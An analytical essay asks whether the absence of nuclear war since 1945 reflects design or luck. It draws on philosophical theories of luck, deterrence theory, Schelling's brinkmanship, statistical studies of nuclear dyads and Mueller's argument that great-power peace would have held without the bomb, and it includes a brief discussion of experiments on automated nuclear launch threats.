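# Whether Humanity Survived the Nuclear Age Through Design or Luck

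## What needs explaining, and what "design" and "luck" mean

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days after bombing Hiroshima. The number of countries with the bomb has since grown from one to nine, and some of them have come through crises in which leaders seriously discussed using it. Historians, political scientists and former officials disagree about why nobody did. Some credit measures designed to prevent nuclear war, such as threats of retaliation, treaties and locks on the weapons. Others think that the great powers had little reason to fight each other anyway, or that a few crises could easily have ended in nuclear war.

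Part of the disagreement is about words. "Nuclear peace" can refer to any of three separate facts, and philosophers have never agreed on what "luck" means.

### The weapons

According to *World nuclear forces*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally for the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the decline came in the 1990s. The total is still falling slowly, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired, and the number available for use is rising again.

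Kristensen and colleagues divide the 2026 total as follows. These are estimates, since most of the governments publish almost nothing.

| Country | Warheads, including retired ones |
| --- | --- |
| Russia | 5,420 |
| United States | 5,042 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

Some 2,100 to 2,200 warheads sit on missiles at high alert, ready to launch at short notice, because an attack could arrive quickly. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less. Both countries therefore run early warning systems, with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and radars that detect the warheads later in flight. A president who waits for the first explosions may lose the missiles in silos, because the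 enemy knows where the silos are. Launch on warning means firing those missiles on the basis of sensor data, before any warhead has landed. Detection, checking and briefing use up part of the half hour. The former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans (2026), in *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*, puts the time left for the president's decision at four to eight minutes.

A state can escape much of this pressure if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that it could still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea are the usual means, since an attacker can't count on finding them. A president who has them can wait to see whether an alarm is real. The United States and Russia have had such submarines for more than half a century, but they also keep land-based missiles on alert, which is why a false alarm can matter. SIPRI counts two trends among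 the most destabilising. One is the spread of missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, which allows a few missiles to threaten many silos. The other is the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, which makes it harder to tell what an incoming missile carries.

### Three facts that often pass for one

Nuclear non-use means that no nuclear weapon has exploded in war since Nagasaki. Wars have continued, including wars between nuclear states and opponents without the bomb. Global Issues' *World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing Their Arsenals* (2026) lists current examples: Russia against Ukraine, the United States against Iran, and Israel against Palestinian and Lebanese forces. Fear of nuclear retaliation by the opponent can't restrain the nuclear state in such wars, although fear of a third country might. Nor could fear of nuclear retaliation have restrained the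 United States from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had the bomb.

The long peace is the absence of direct, full-scale war between great powers since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis popularized the phrase in the 1980s, but in a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he asks whether it is a stretch to call a period with so many devastating limited wars a peace. In University of Chicago Magazine's *The nuclear gamble*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro claims that no two nuclear powers have ever fought a major war, and that none of the top 40 economies have fought each other directly in the nuclear age. The second claim is too strong, because American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The long peace itself holds only if China, which had no bomb until 1964, did not yet count as a great power. The first claim depends on what counts as a "major"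 war. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) describes the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states.

The remaining fact to explain is that no nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, although aircraft carrying them have crashed and burned. Deterrence can't explain this, because a faulty switch could set off a bomb whether or not anybody feared retaliation. Similarly, a safety device that keeps a bomb from going off in a fire doesn't limit what a president may order.

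People often confuse accidental detonation with inadvertent nuclear war, which begins with a deliberate order based on a false belief, for instance after a false warning of attack. The weapons and locks would work as intended in such a war, because the person with the authority to unlock the weapons would have done so. The war would still end non-use, which could also end in other ways. Bunn grants that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but lists ways one could still start: unintended escalation, miscalculation in the heat of the moment, unauthorised use, wrong information, or a leader who thinks that a limited strike would avert defeat without bringing on a devastating reply. An explanation of non-use has to cover all of these or leave some of them to another explanation.

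### Three accounts of luck

In an example from an article on moral luck in the magazine Nautilus, two friends get equally drunk and drive home separately by similar routes. One kills somebody crossing the street, and the other, Riley, gets home without incident. Most people would call Riley lucky. Philosophers have three main theories of what luck is, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* explains each one and its problems.

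One theory is that an event is lucky for people if it matters to them and is beyond their control. Riley had no control over whether anyone stepped off the kerb. The standard objection is that the sunrise matters to us and nobody controls it, yet we aren't lucky that it happens. The philosopher Fernando Broncano-Berrocal answers by widening the notion of control to include cases like a pilot using autopilot, who is monitoring the plane and could take over. We monitor sunrises in the same way and plan around them. Riley was steering the car but was in poor shape to monitor anything.

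On the modal account, which Duncan Pritchard has done most to develop, an event is lucky if it occurred but would not have occurred in many situations that differ only slightly from the actual one and share its relevant starting conditions. Had a pedestrian left a bar ten seconds earlier, Riley might be the one in court. Philosophers call an outcome like this modally fragile.

On the probability account, a lucky event is one that was unlikely beforehand. Nicholas Rescher turns this into a formula, in which S is how much the event matters and P its probability:

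Luck = S × (1 − P)

This account gives an odd result for Riley, because most drunk drives end safely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious crash was 1 in 500, so the probability of getting home was 0.998. On the simple version of the account, Riley was not lucky, and on Rescher's version Riley was lucky only if S is large enough to offset multiplying it by 0.002. The same difficulty is clearer in Russian roulette, where the player survives five times out of six and everybody still calls the survivor lucky.

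Whether an outcome counts as lucky also depends on whether we judge a single event or a whole series. If Riley drives home drunk every night at those odds, the chance of a clean record is about 48 per cent after one year and 23 per cent after two. A probability theorist could therefore call the two-year record lucky without calling any single night lucky. Nuclear non-use is such a record, now 81 years long, while a close call (an event that might have led to a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war but did not) is more like a single night.

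One problem with the modal account is that someone has to choose which starting conditions to hold fixed, and *On luck and modality* argues that no fact about nearby possibilities settles the choice. If we hold fixed that Riley drove through empty streets at four in the morning, hardly any small change leads to a death, but many do if the hour can vary. Similarly, when an officer rightly disbelieves a false warning of attack, the good outcome looks solid if the officer's training and temperament stay fixed, but fragile if a different officer could have been on duty. This matters for nuclear history because two historians could agree on every detail of that night and still disagree about whether the outcome was luck.

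Jennifer Lackey, in *What luck is not* (2008), concluded that neither lack of control nor fragility is necessary or sufficient for luck. Nobody has produced a definition free of counterexamples. For nuclear history, it makes sense to require both conditions and define luck as a good outcome that the actors did not control and that a small change in circumstances could have reversed. Neil Levy and E. J. Coffman have defended similar hybrid definitions. This definition does not require the outcome to have been improbable, because of the example of the roulette player.

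Levy says an outcome can be lucky even if only a small share of the ways events could easily have gone were bad. The higher the stakes, the smaller that share can be. Coffman objects that everyone who steps off an aeroplane would then count as lucky to be alive. The objection is strong here because the stakes in a nuclear war are so high that, by Levy's rule, almost any risk would make survival lucky. It is more useful to ask how much luck there was, and in which event.

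Hill's *Does folk disagreement about ambiguous lucky cases warrant an error theory?* discusses two experiments by Steven Hales and Jennifer Johnson. Subjects rated how lucky people were, including Tsutomu Yamaguchi, who was in Hiroshima on business when the first bomb fell, had returned home to Nagasaki when the second fell, and lived to 93. Optimists tended to rate such stories as luckier than pessimists did. Hales and Johnson then split each story into its bad part and its good part. Every subject rated the bad parts as unlucky to some degree, and 97 per cent rated the good parts as lucky. Much of the original disagreement may have come from people rating different events. The same problem could easily arise in judging something as long and tangled as a nuclear crisis.

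### A definition of design that evidence could refute

Nuclear non-use counts as the result of design if people adopted a practice in order to prevent nuclear war, the practice did prevent it, and it would still have done so had circumstances been slightly different. A plan followed by a good outcome should not be enough to say that the outcome came about by design.

The last two parts follow a distinction in Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006). In one case, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. The bottle would not have broken without the impact, and the impact would also have broken it in many other circumstances, such as a minute later, ten feet to the right, or on a warmer day. In a second case, Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch just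 as it depended on the rock in the first case, but it would not without Billy or his promise. Woodward calls this second kind of causation sensitive, and argues that people tend to regard highly sensitive causal claims as defective or at least unusual. A nuclear safeguard that worked only because of an arrangement like Billy's would be a poor example of design.

The causal test is strict when applied to Riley. Suppose Riley had handed the keys to a sober friend. On most nights this makes no difference, because Riley would have got home anyway. The friend prevents a death only on the night when somebody steps into the road. On the other nights, one can make only the weaker claim that the friend usefully lowered the risk. The same is true of nuclear safeguards, so the best evidence for design comes from occasions when something went wrong and the safeguard dealt with it. People also cite those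 occasions as evidence of luck.

Backups complicate the test. If the car also has automatic brakes, taking away either the friend or the brakes still leaves the pedestrian alive, so neither seems to have caused the good outcome. The usual remedy, which Woodward endorses, is to imagine one of them absent and ask what difference the other makes. When several safeguards overlap, judging them as a set is fairer.

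Robustness comes in degrees. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis: a shot through the heart at close range would kill in almost any weather and whatever the victim's health or income. Few causes are that dependable. A warning system might cope with one faulty sensor but fail if two went wrong during a crisis. Control and luck also come in degrees, so one event can involve both. In Coffman's example, a lifeguard arrives at work very early by accident, sees a swimmer drowning and competently rescues the swimmer. The lifeguard was there by luck but saved the swimmer through skill, so there is no good answer to whether the whole episode was luck.

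An outcome can be due to neither luck nor design. Pritchard distinguishes luck from fortune, his word for good things that are beyond our control but not fragile, such as good health. If the great powers had no wish to fight after 1945, the non-use of nuclear weapons may have been robust without anyone having planned it.

A good outcome is weak evidence of which of these produced it. At the odds above, a safe arrival is about 99.8 per cent likely if Riley drives and close to certain if the sober friend does, so finding Riley's car in the drive the next morning is almost no evidence of who drove. Two years of safe arrivals would favour the friend by roughly four to one, but someone who had ridden in the car on a single night would know more.

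### The explanations on offer

- Nuclear deterrence: leaders held back because they expected unacceptable retaliation.
- No wish to fight: the great powers had enough reasons to avoid another world war without the bomb, a view that the political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s.
- A nuclear taboo: leaders came to share the belief that using the weapons is wrong, and this restrained them even when use might have paid.
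- Treaties, hotlines and shared rules: rivals found ways to limit their arsenals and clear up misunderstandings before these turned into wars.
- Safeguards built into the weapons: devices such as permissive action links, which are coded locks, kept warheads from going off by accident or without authorisation.
- Luck: in at least some close calls, as the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues, neither the leaders nor their safeguards controlled the outcome.

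## The case that nuclear deterrence kept the peace

The idea that fear of retaliation could prevent war is almost as old as the atomic bomb. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a 2023 review essay on theories of nuclear weapons and war, quotes the economist Jacob Viner, who speculated in November 1945 that statesmen and peoples might become determined to avoid war once everyone recognised that it could bring nuclear strikes. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie developed the idea into a policy. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but must now be to avert them. The first requirement, he argued, was a guarantee that the country could retaliate after a surprise attack.

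The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that this requirement is easy to meet. A country needs only a few bombs that its enemy can't be sure of destroying, and the enemy's leaders don't have to be clever to see what those bombs could do. Waltz concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful, which few other believers in deterrence have accepted. In a 1986 essay on the long peace, Gaddis attributed it partly to the simplicity of a contest between two powers and to the satellites that let each watch the other, but he also thought that nuclear weapons had made leaders on both sides more sober about where a crisis could lead.

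Robert Jervis gave the fullest version of this argument in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Before nuclear weapons, a country protected its cities by defeating the enemy's forces. When both sides have a second-strike capability, the losing side can still destroy the winning side, so neither can win in any useful sense. Even conventional war between them should be rare, because it might escalate. People who hold this theory usually also conclude that arms races are pointless, because extra warheads add nothing, and that allies and strategic territory matter less than they used to. They usually expect crises to be rare too, because the side defending the status quo tends to care more about the outcome and to prevail.

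### Why a small risk is enough

Suppose a leader wants to seize a neighbour's province and would accept 50,000 deaths at home to have it. The attack succeeds unless the war escalates. In a world without nuclear weapons, escalation means a long war that kills 500,000 of the leader's own people. With them, it means retaliation that kills 50 million. Let G be the value of the province, C the cost of escalation and p its probability. Attacking pays only if

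(1 − p) × G > p × C, or equivalently p < G / (G + C)

Without nuclear weapons, the leader should attack if the chance of escalation is below about 9 per cent. With them, the chance must be below about 0.1 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected gain from attacking is worth 49,500 lives in either case, but the expected loss is 5,000 lives without nuclear weapons and 500,000 with them.

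A surprise attack on the neighbour's missiles doesn't help much. Even if the leader is 90 per cent sure of destroying all of them, the expected loss is still 5 million lives, which is why Waltz thought that small arsenals could deter. Nuclear weapons also deter because the losses are easy to foresee. The leaders who went to war in 1914 could imagine a short, victorious campaign. A group of Harvard scholars suggested in 1983 that those leaders would have held back if a crystal ball had shown them Europe in 1918. On this view, nuclear weapons make the results of a war that clear to every leader in advance.

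The example doesn't explain where p comes from. If the neighbour answered the loss of a province with nuclear weapons, it would lose its own cities in return, and no sane leader would choose that. An attacker who understands this might put the risk at zero and attack.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a leader could make a nuclear threat believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over a province is not credible, because the war would destroy the leader's own country, but a leader can credibly take a step that makes one slightly more likely. Such steps include putting bombers on alert and sending troops where they might clash with the enemy. A frightened officer or a misread radar screen could then start a war that neither government ordered. Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped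 together on a cliff. Although neither would believe a threat to jump, one can frighten the other by dancing near the edge.

In the example above, the neighbour would only have to create a one-in-500 chance of nuclear war, which is twice the risk the attacker can justify. But the neighbour runs the same risk. If it also stands to lose 50 million people, resisting means an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and makes sense only if it values the province about twice as highly as the attacker does. Jervis thought defenders usually do care more. *Just Like Yesterday?* lists reasons to doubt this. Both sides may think they are defending the status quo, and each may expect the other to back down first, so both may raise the risk of war.

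Schelling's mechanism is hard to classify as either design or luck. Leaders adopt it to prevent an attack, and if none comes because the enemy fears losing control, the policy has worked as designed. However, the policy needs a real chance of disaster that the leaders don't control, so they are also lucky each time they run that risk and nothing goes wrong. Leaders could in principle bluff with forces much safer than they look, but the great Cold War alerts involved real bombers and missiles. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig's dataset, criticised by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann in Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, contains 20 nuclear crises. If each had carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one in all 20 would have been about 67 per cent.

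This also creates a conflict between deterrence and safety. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that stable deterrence requires arsenals that aren't prone to accidental or unauthorised use. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, though, perfect control would invite conflict, because no enemy would fear that a limited war might get out of hand. Both points seem right, but nobody knows how to measure the amount of danger that would restrain conventional war without leading to disaster.

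In most versions of Schelling's threat, a person still has to decide to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked whether a threat is more believable when a computer decides. A partial precedent is Dead Hand, a Soviet system that used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe it as a defensive system meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead. They ask whether an aggressor could instead use automation to keep others from helping a victim.

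In one experiment, British participants imagined that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops there. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points, and the share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

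In a third experiment, with 117 members of parliament, support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower under the automated threat. Yet the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, so the automated threat seems to have deterred them more without being more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters. All the subjects were answering a questionnaire and had read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine was switched on. The results still give some support to Schelling's idea that giving up control can be an advantage, but an automated system would also remove the officer who might recognise a false alarm.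 The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that a fixation on AI launching the weapons has led people to neglect more realistic threats.

### Smaller wars between nuclear states

Stability at the nuclear level may permit, or even encourage, violence below it, because if both sides know that neither would start a nuclear war over a limited fight, a limited fight begins to look safe. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed this out in the 1960s, and it is now called the stability-instability paradox. The idea was circulating in government before Snyder wrote about it. *Just Like Yesterday?* quotes President Eisenhower, who was sceptical of the idea, repeating somebody's remark at a meeting in May 1958 that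 mutual deterrence was an umbrella under which small wars could be fought.

Under the paradox, p in the example can fall below one in a thousand, which makes the attack worthwhile again. Jervis replied that it rarely falls that far, because escalation can happen even when nobody wants it. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model of the trade-off, in which each side's incentive to strike first depends on the other's ability to retaliate and on what each expects the other to do. In the model, the probability of conventional war falls dramatically when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. So a reform that makes nuclear forces less vulnerable could make conventional war more likely, even if it made any given crisis less dangerous.

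Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly on a few occasions, and three of them test the argument.

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and two weeks later the Soviet army retaliated with artillery and rockets. The fighting killed dozens of Soviet soldiers and an uncertain number of Chinese. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had little means of delivering one, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. Soviet nuclear superiority did not prevent the ambush. That summer Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites, and in September the two premiers met at Beijing airport and agreed to talks. Fear of nuclear war probably helped to end the crisis, although Moscow had other reasons for restraint, including the prospect of a long land war against the world's most populous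 country. The crisis is weak evidence about the effects of mutual second-strike capability, because China had no such capability.

The Kargil war is harder to reconcile with the theory. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops to occupy mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back in a war that lasted about two months. It is the only conflict between two nuclear-armed states listed as a war by the Correlates of War project, a standard database that requires at least 1,000 battle deaths.

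The political scientists S. Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly have long disagreed about how to interpret the Kargil war. Kapur thinks that the bomb emboldened Pakistan, which could expect fear of escalation to limit India's response. Ganguly credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the war small. Both could be right, since Kapur is explaining why the war started and Ganguly why it stayed limited. *Just Like Yesterday?* reports a finding by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald that the danger of inadvertent escalation was low at Kargil because of the remote location, India's firm control of its weapons and clear red lines. That fits the theory that fear of losing control is what prevents war. Early in the conflict, India held back from widening it, probably in part because it feared nuclear use. Pakistan's withdrawal is weaker evidence for deterrence, since Pakistan was losing on the battlefield and had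 no diplomatic support.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it called militant bases in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. The two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May. India had kept its aircraft on its own side of the line in 1999, but this time it hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. This suggests Indian leaders had grown more confident that they could control escalation, as the paradox would predict. But both governments stopped within days, and neither sent an army across the border.

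India and Pakistan fought wars in 1947, 1965 and 1971, before either had a usable nuclear weapon, and Pakistan lost its eastern half in the last of them. They have not fought a war on that scale since. This supports the claim that nuclear weapons limit wars between rivals, although Bangladesh's independence also removed one source of conflict between the two countries.

### What the statistics can show

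Statistical studies avoid relying on a few cases by comparing every pair of countries in every year. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that when only one country in a pair has nuclear weapons, militarised disputes and war are more likely. When both have them, the odds of war drop steeply, but lower-level violence does not follow the same pattern, and Rauchhaus took this as support for the stability-instability paradox. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the counts behind the result on war:

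| Pair of countries | Observations | Wars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 454,814 | 62 |

The absence of war between nuclear-armed states in 805 observations is weak evidence by itself, because wars are rare between any two states. At the rate of the other pairs, 805 observations would produce only about 0.11 wars, so there was roughly a 90 per cent chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons did nothing. But most pairs are like Bolivia and Nepal, which have no quarrel and no way to reach each other, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had armies facing each other across Germany. If nuclear rivals would otherwise have fought 30 times as often as the average pair, the expected number of wars would be about 3.3, and the chance of seeing none would be about 4 per cent. The result therefore depends on how likely these rivals were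 to fight without the bomb, which is what Mueller disputes. The count also omits the Kargil war between India and Pakistan. Including it would give nuclear pairs a war rate about nine times that of the others.

The zero also causes a technical problem. Researchers usually estimate such effects with logistic regression, which finds the effect size that best fits the data. When one group has no wars at all, a larger deterrent effect always fits slightly better, so there is no finite best estimate. The political scientists Bell and Miller reported in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing* (2013) that a computational error had led Rauchhaus to overstate the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Their full article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), corrected for the problem and found that pairs with two nuclear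 states were not significantly less likely to go to war. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict. Bell and Miller attributed this to nuclear states expanding their interests after getting the bomb, rather than using it as a shield to attack conventionally stronger opponents.

The correction has its own bias. In the simplest case, it adds half an observation to each of the four cells in a table of war against nuclear status. That hardly changes the war rate for 454,814 observations, but for the nuclear pairs it turns zero wars into half a war in 806. As Beiser-McGrath points out, nuclear pairs then appear about 4.5 times as warlike as other pairs, although they fought no wars in the data. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, likewise found that the method often builds in stronger assumptions than even a very sceptical researcher would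 choose. Bell and Miller showed that the enormous effect in the earlier study was an error, but their result is poor evidence that there is no effect.

Later studies have produced mixed evidence. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a 2023 re-analysis of Bell and Miller's data, found that the evidence that nuclear states are more aggressive depended on treating very different pairs of countries as comparable. The evidence that other countries are less likely to attack nuclear states held up better. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the mixed results to the neglect of indirect conflicts, in which rivals fight through others. Wars between nuclear states are too rare for any of these methods to show whether the deterrent effect is strong or weak.

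### Why states kept seeking an advantage

Throughout the Cold War, the United States kept building weapons that could destroy the enemy's missiles, which it had little reason to do if a second-strike capability was enough to keep it safe. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green used declassified documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that American officials treated the nuclear balance as worth competing over, and even used arms control talks to protect their technical lead. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that such officials had good reason, because the ability to retaliate has varied over time, and better sensors, more accurate missiles and AI are now eroding it. They add that a small arsenal may deter an attack in peacetime but become a target once fighting starts, because the enemy would want to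 destroy it before it could be used.

Despite their criticisms, Lieber and Press write that nuclear weapons helped to prevent great-power war, and Green accepts that the record is consistent with the theory on this point. They may concede too much, because if the theory wrongly predicts an end to arms races and competition for allies, its success in predicting peace could be a coincidence. The historian Francis Gavin adds that the existence of nuclear weapons generated the most dangerous crises of the Cold War. Where that is true, deterrence deserves less credit for ending a crisis peacefully, since there might have been no crisis without the weapons.

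One reply is that the United States is unusual. *Just Like Yesterday?* notes that British and French policy is much closer to what the theory predicts, and that no other country has promised nuclear protection to so many allies. The pursuit of superiority may also have been a mistake. Kroenig's study found that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises. But Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out in Duck of Minerva that the study entered each confrontation twice, once from each side, which turned 20 crises into 52 observations. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, recalculated the uncertainty and found that superiority no longer had a statistically significant effect. Having an arsenal that could survive an attack was more consistently associated with winning, as Brodie and Jervis would have expected, though Higgins et al. warn that inferring anything from so few crises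 is extremely difficult.

Another reply is that competition makes leaders more afraid of losing control. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has to disperse them or put them on alert in a crisis, which makes the other side worry about accidents. Lieber and Press object that countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them, as Argentina did when it invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, so fear of escalation can't be very powerful. *Just Like Yesterday?* answers that the danger is smaller when only one side has the bomb, because there is no enemy arsenal to pre-empt and a false alarm is less likely to lead to a launch.

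Green makes the more basic objection that if nuclear war could start through some irrational process that leaders don't control, it ought to threaten peacetime as well. *Just Like Yesterday?* responds that the danger rises in a crisis, when armed forces begin procedures they have rarely practised, and that leaders often learn the details only then. The effects of American military orders repeatedly surprised Kennedy during the Cuban crisis. This danger can keep the peace only if leaders discover how little control they have while they can still stop the escalation.

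## The case that the great powers did not need nuclear weapons to stay at peace

Nuclear deterrence could have prevented a third world war only if one would otherwise have happened. Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the postwar world might have turned out much the same if nobody had built the bomb. If so, the long peace did not depend on nuclear weapons. The peace also explains much of why they have not been used, since countries that never go to war with each other have no occasion to use them.

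### Four reasons not to fight

The Second World War killed some 50 million people, and most who lived through it were horrified at the thought of another. Memory alone can't explain the peace, because many countries had suffered as badly in the First World War and fought again twenty years later. Mueller adds that the countries that wanted more territory had now lost. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could still start a world war, and each had emerged from the last one dominant in its own region.

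Soviet ideology also favoured revolution, subversion and civil war over a direct attack on a strong opponent. Mueller (2018), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that every Warsaw Pact war scenario presumed that NATO had started the war. Those plans were made when NATO had nuclear weapons, so they can't show what Soviet leaders would have planned without nuclear weapons. But they count against the idea that Moscow was eager to attack and only the bomb deterred it.

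The last premise is fear of escalation. The leaders who started the two world wars thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. After 1945, Mueller argues, Soviet leaders had good reason to expect one, because they had seen what American industry could do. While fighting Germany and Japan, the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 16 million pairs of boots and over half a pound of food per Soviet soldier per day. If the Soviet Union had overrun Western Europe, it would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop the Americans from mobilising.

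Mueller's main test case is Korea. The United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons in 1950, but this did not prevent the North from invading the South with at least Stalin's acquiescence. The United States then fought hard for a place it had called peripheral, and the Soviet Union never sponsored another invasion of the same kind. Mueller thinks the prospect of a big conventional war was enough to deter it. It may have been, but both nuclear arsenals were growing quickly in the same years, so the Korean case doesn't show whether that prospect would have been enough on its own.

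Mueller compares a nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and another world war to a jump from the 5th. The first is more frightening, but nobody who finds life even minimally satisfying is likely to do either. In the earlier province example, a 9 per cent risk of escalation was too high to justify an attack even without nuclear weapons. Mueller is in effect claiming that an attack on Western Europe would have carried a far higher risk than that.

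Mueller calls the peace overdetermined, meaning that the four reasons together were more than enough to keep it, although the memory of a terrible war had already failed once to do so by itself. Mueller also concedes that nuclear weapons might help against another leader like Hitler, as extra insurance against an unlikely calamity.

Long before nuclear weapons existed, Holland (in 1713) and Sweden (in 1721) left the contest between great powers, although both could have stayed in it for a while. Many prominent Europeans thought war healthy or noble before 1914, but few did after 1918. Between 1945 and 1988, the 48 richest countries did not fight each other, with minor exceptions such as the Falklands War and the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Nuclear weapons can hardly explain why Spain and Italy were at peace. Mueller predicted that the arms race would wither through boredom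 once political tension fell, and the American and Russian arsenals did shrink steeply in the 1990s, though treaties helped. The prediction that war was becoming obsolete in developed countries has held up less well, given the wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine.

### What nuclear weapons added

Jervis replied in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same issue of *International Security*. He agreed that the superpowers had little to gain from war and that Hitler had been exceptional, but thought that nuclear weapons had changed the consequences of war in ways that conventional weapons could not.

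One change nuclear weapons brought was that an all-out war might leave no functioning society on either side. The Second World War, by contrast, destroyed the three regimes that began it, but most of their people survived and many went on to prosper. The victors fared better still. Soviet leaders may have thought the war worth fighting even apart from the need to stop Hitler, because of the power and prestige it brought them. When one side can win in this sense, a leader can hope to be on that side.

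Nuclear weapons also changed the speed of war. A conventional war takes years to do enormous damage, and either government can ask for terms along the way, so an attacker can plan to stop if things go badly. A nuclear war could destroy both countries within days or hours, and neither government could count on having time to bargain.

Conventional wars can also be short, as Germany showed in 1940 and Israel in 1967. According to Jervis, most American officials believed for many years that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe at low cost. If it had pushed the Americans off the continent, they might have made peace rather than fight the Second World War again.­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

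This point deserves more weight than the rest of the reply because Mueller's argument holds only if Soviet leaders were fairly sure that any war would be long. If they had put the chance of a long war at 5 per cent, the attack in the province example would have made sense without nuclear weapons but not with them.

One state's precautions often make another less secure, and Jervis notes that wars have broken out even between countries whose main aim was to keep what they had. Nuclear weapons help prevent such wars because nobody can see an all-out war as a route to safety.

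Both writers thought a third world war unlikely even without the bomb, but they differ over how unlikely. A 1 per cent chance each year would have made war improbable in any given crisis, but would have added up to about 36 per cent between 1945 and 1989. Historians may never be able to settle a difference of that size from documents. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, points out that historians have read millions of pages about the First World War and still disagree about what caused it, and that explaining why a war never happened is harder.

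### Trade, democracy, borders and attitudes

Other scholars have proposed causes of peace that would also have operated without nuclear weapons. Each predicts peace between different countries.

Norman Angell argued in 1909 that conquest was no longer profitable in a world of interdependent economies, and Richard Rosecrance developed a similar idea in the 1980s. If they are right, countries that trade heavily should rarely fight. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, so trade can't explain much of the peace between them. The evidence for other countries is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (2024) repeated an earlier analysis using full-scale wars instead of smaller military disputes, and found no effect from either trade or alliances. Wars are so rare that the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

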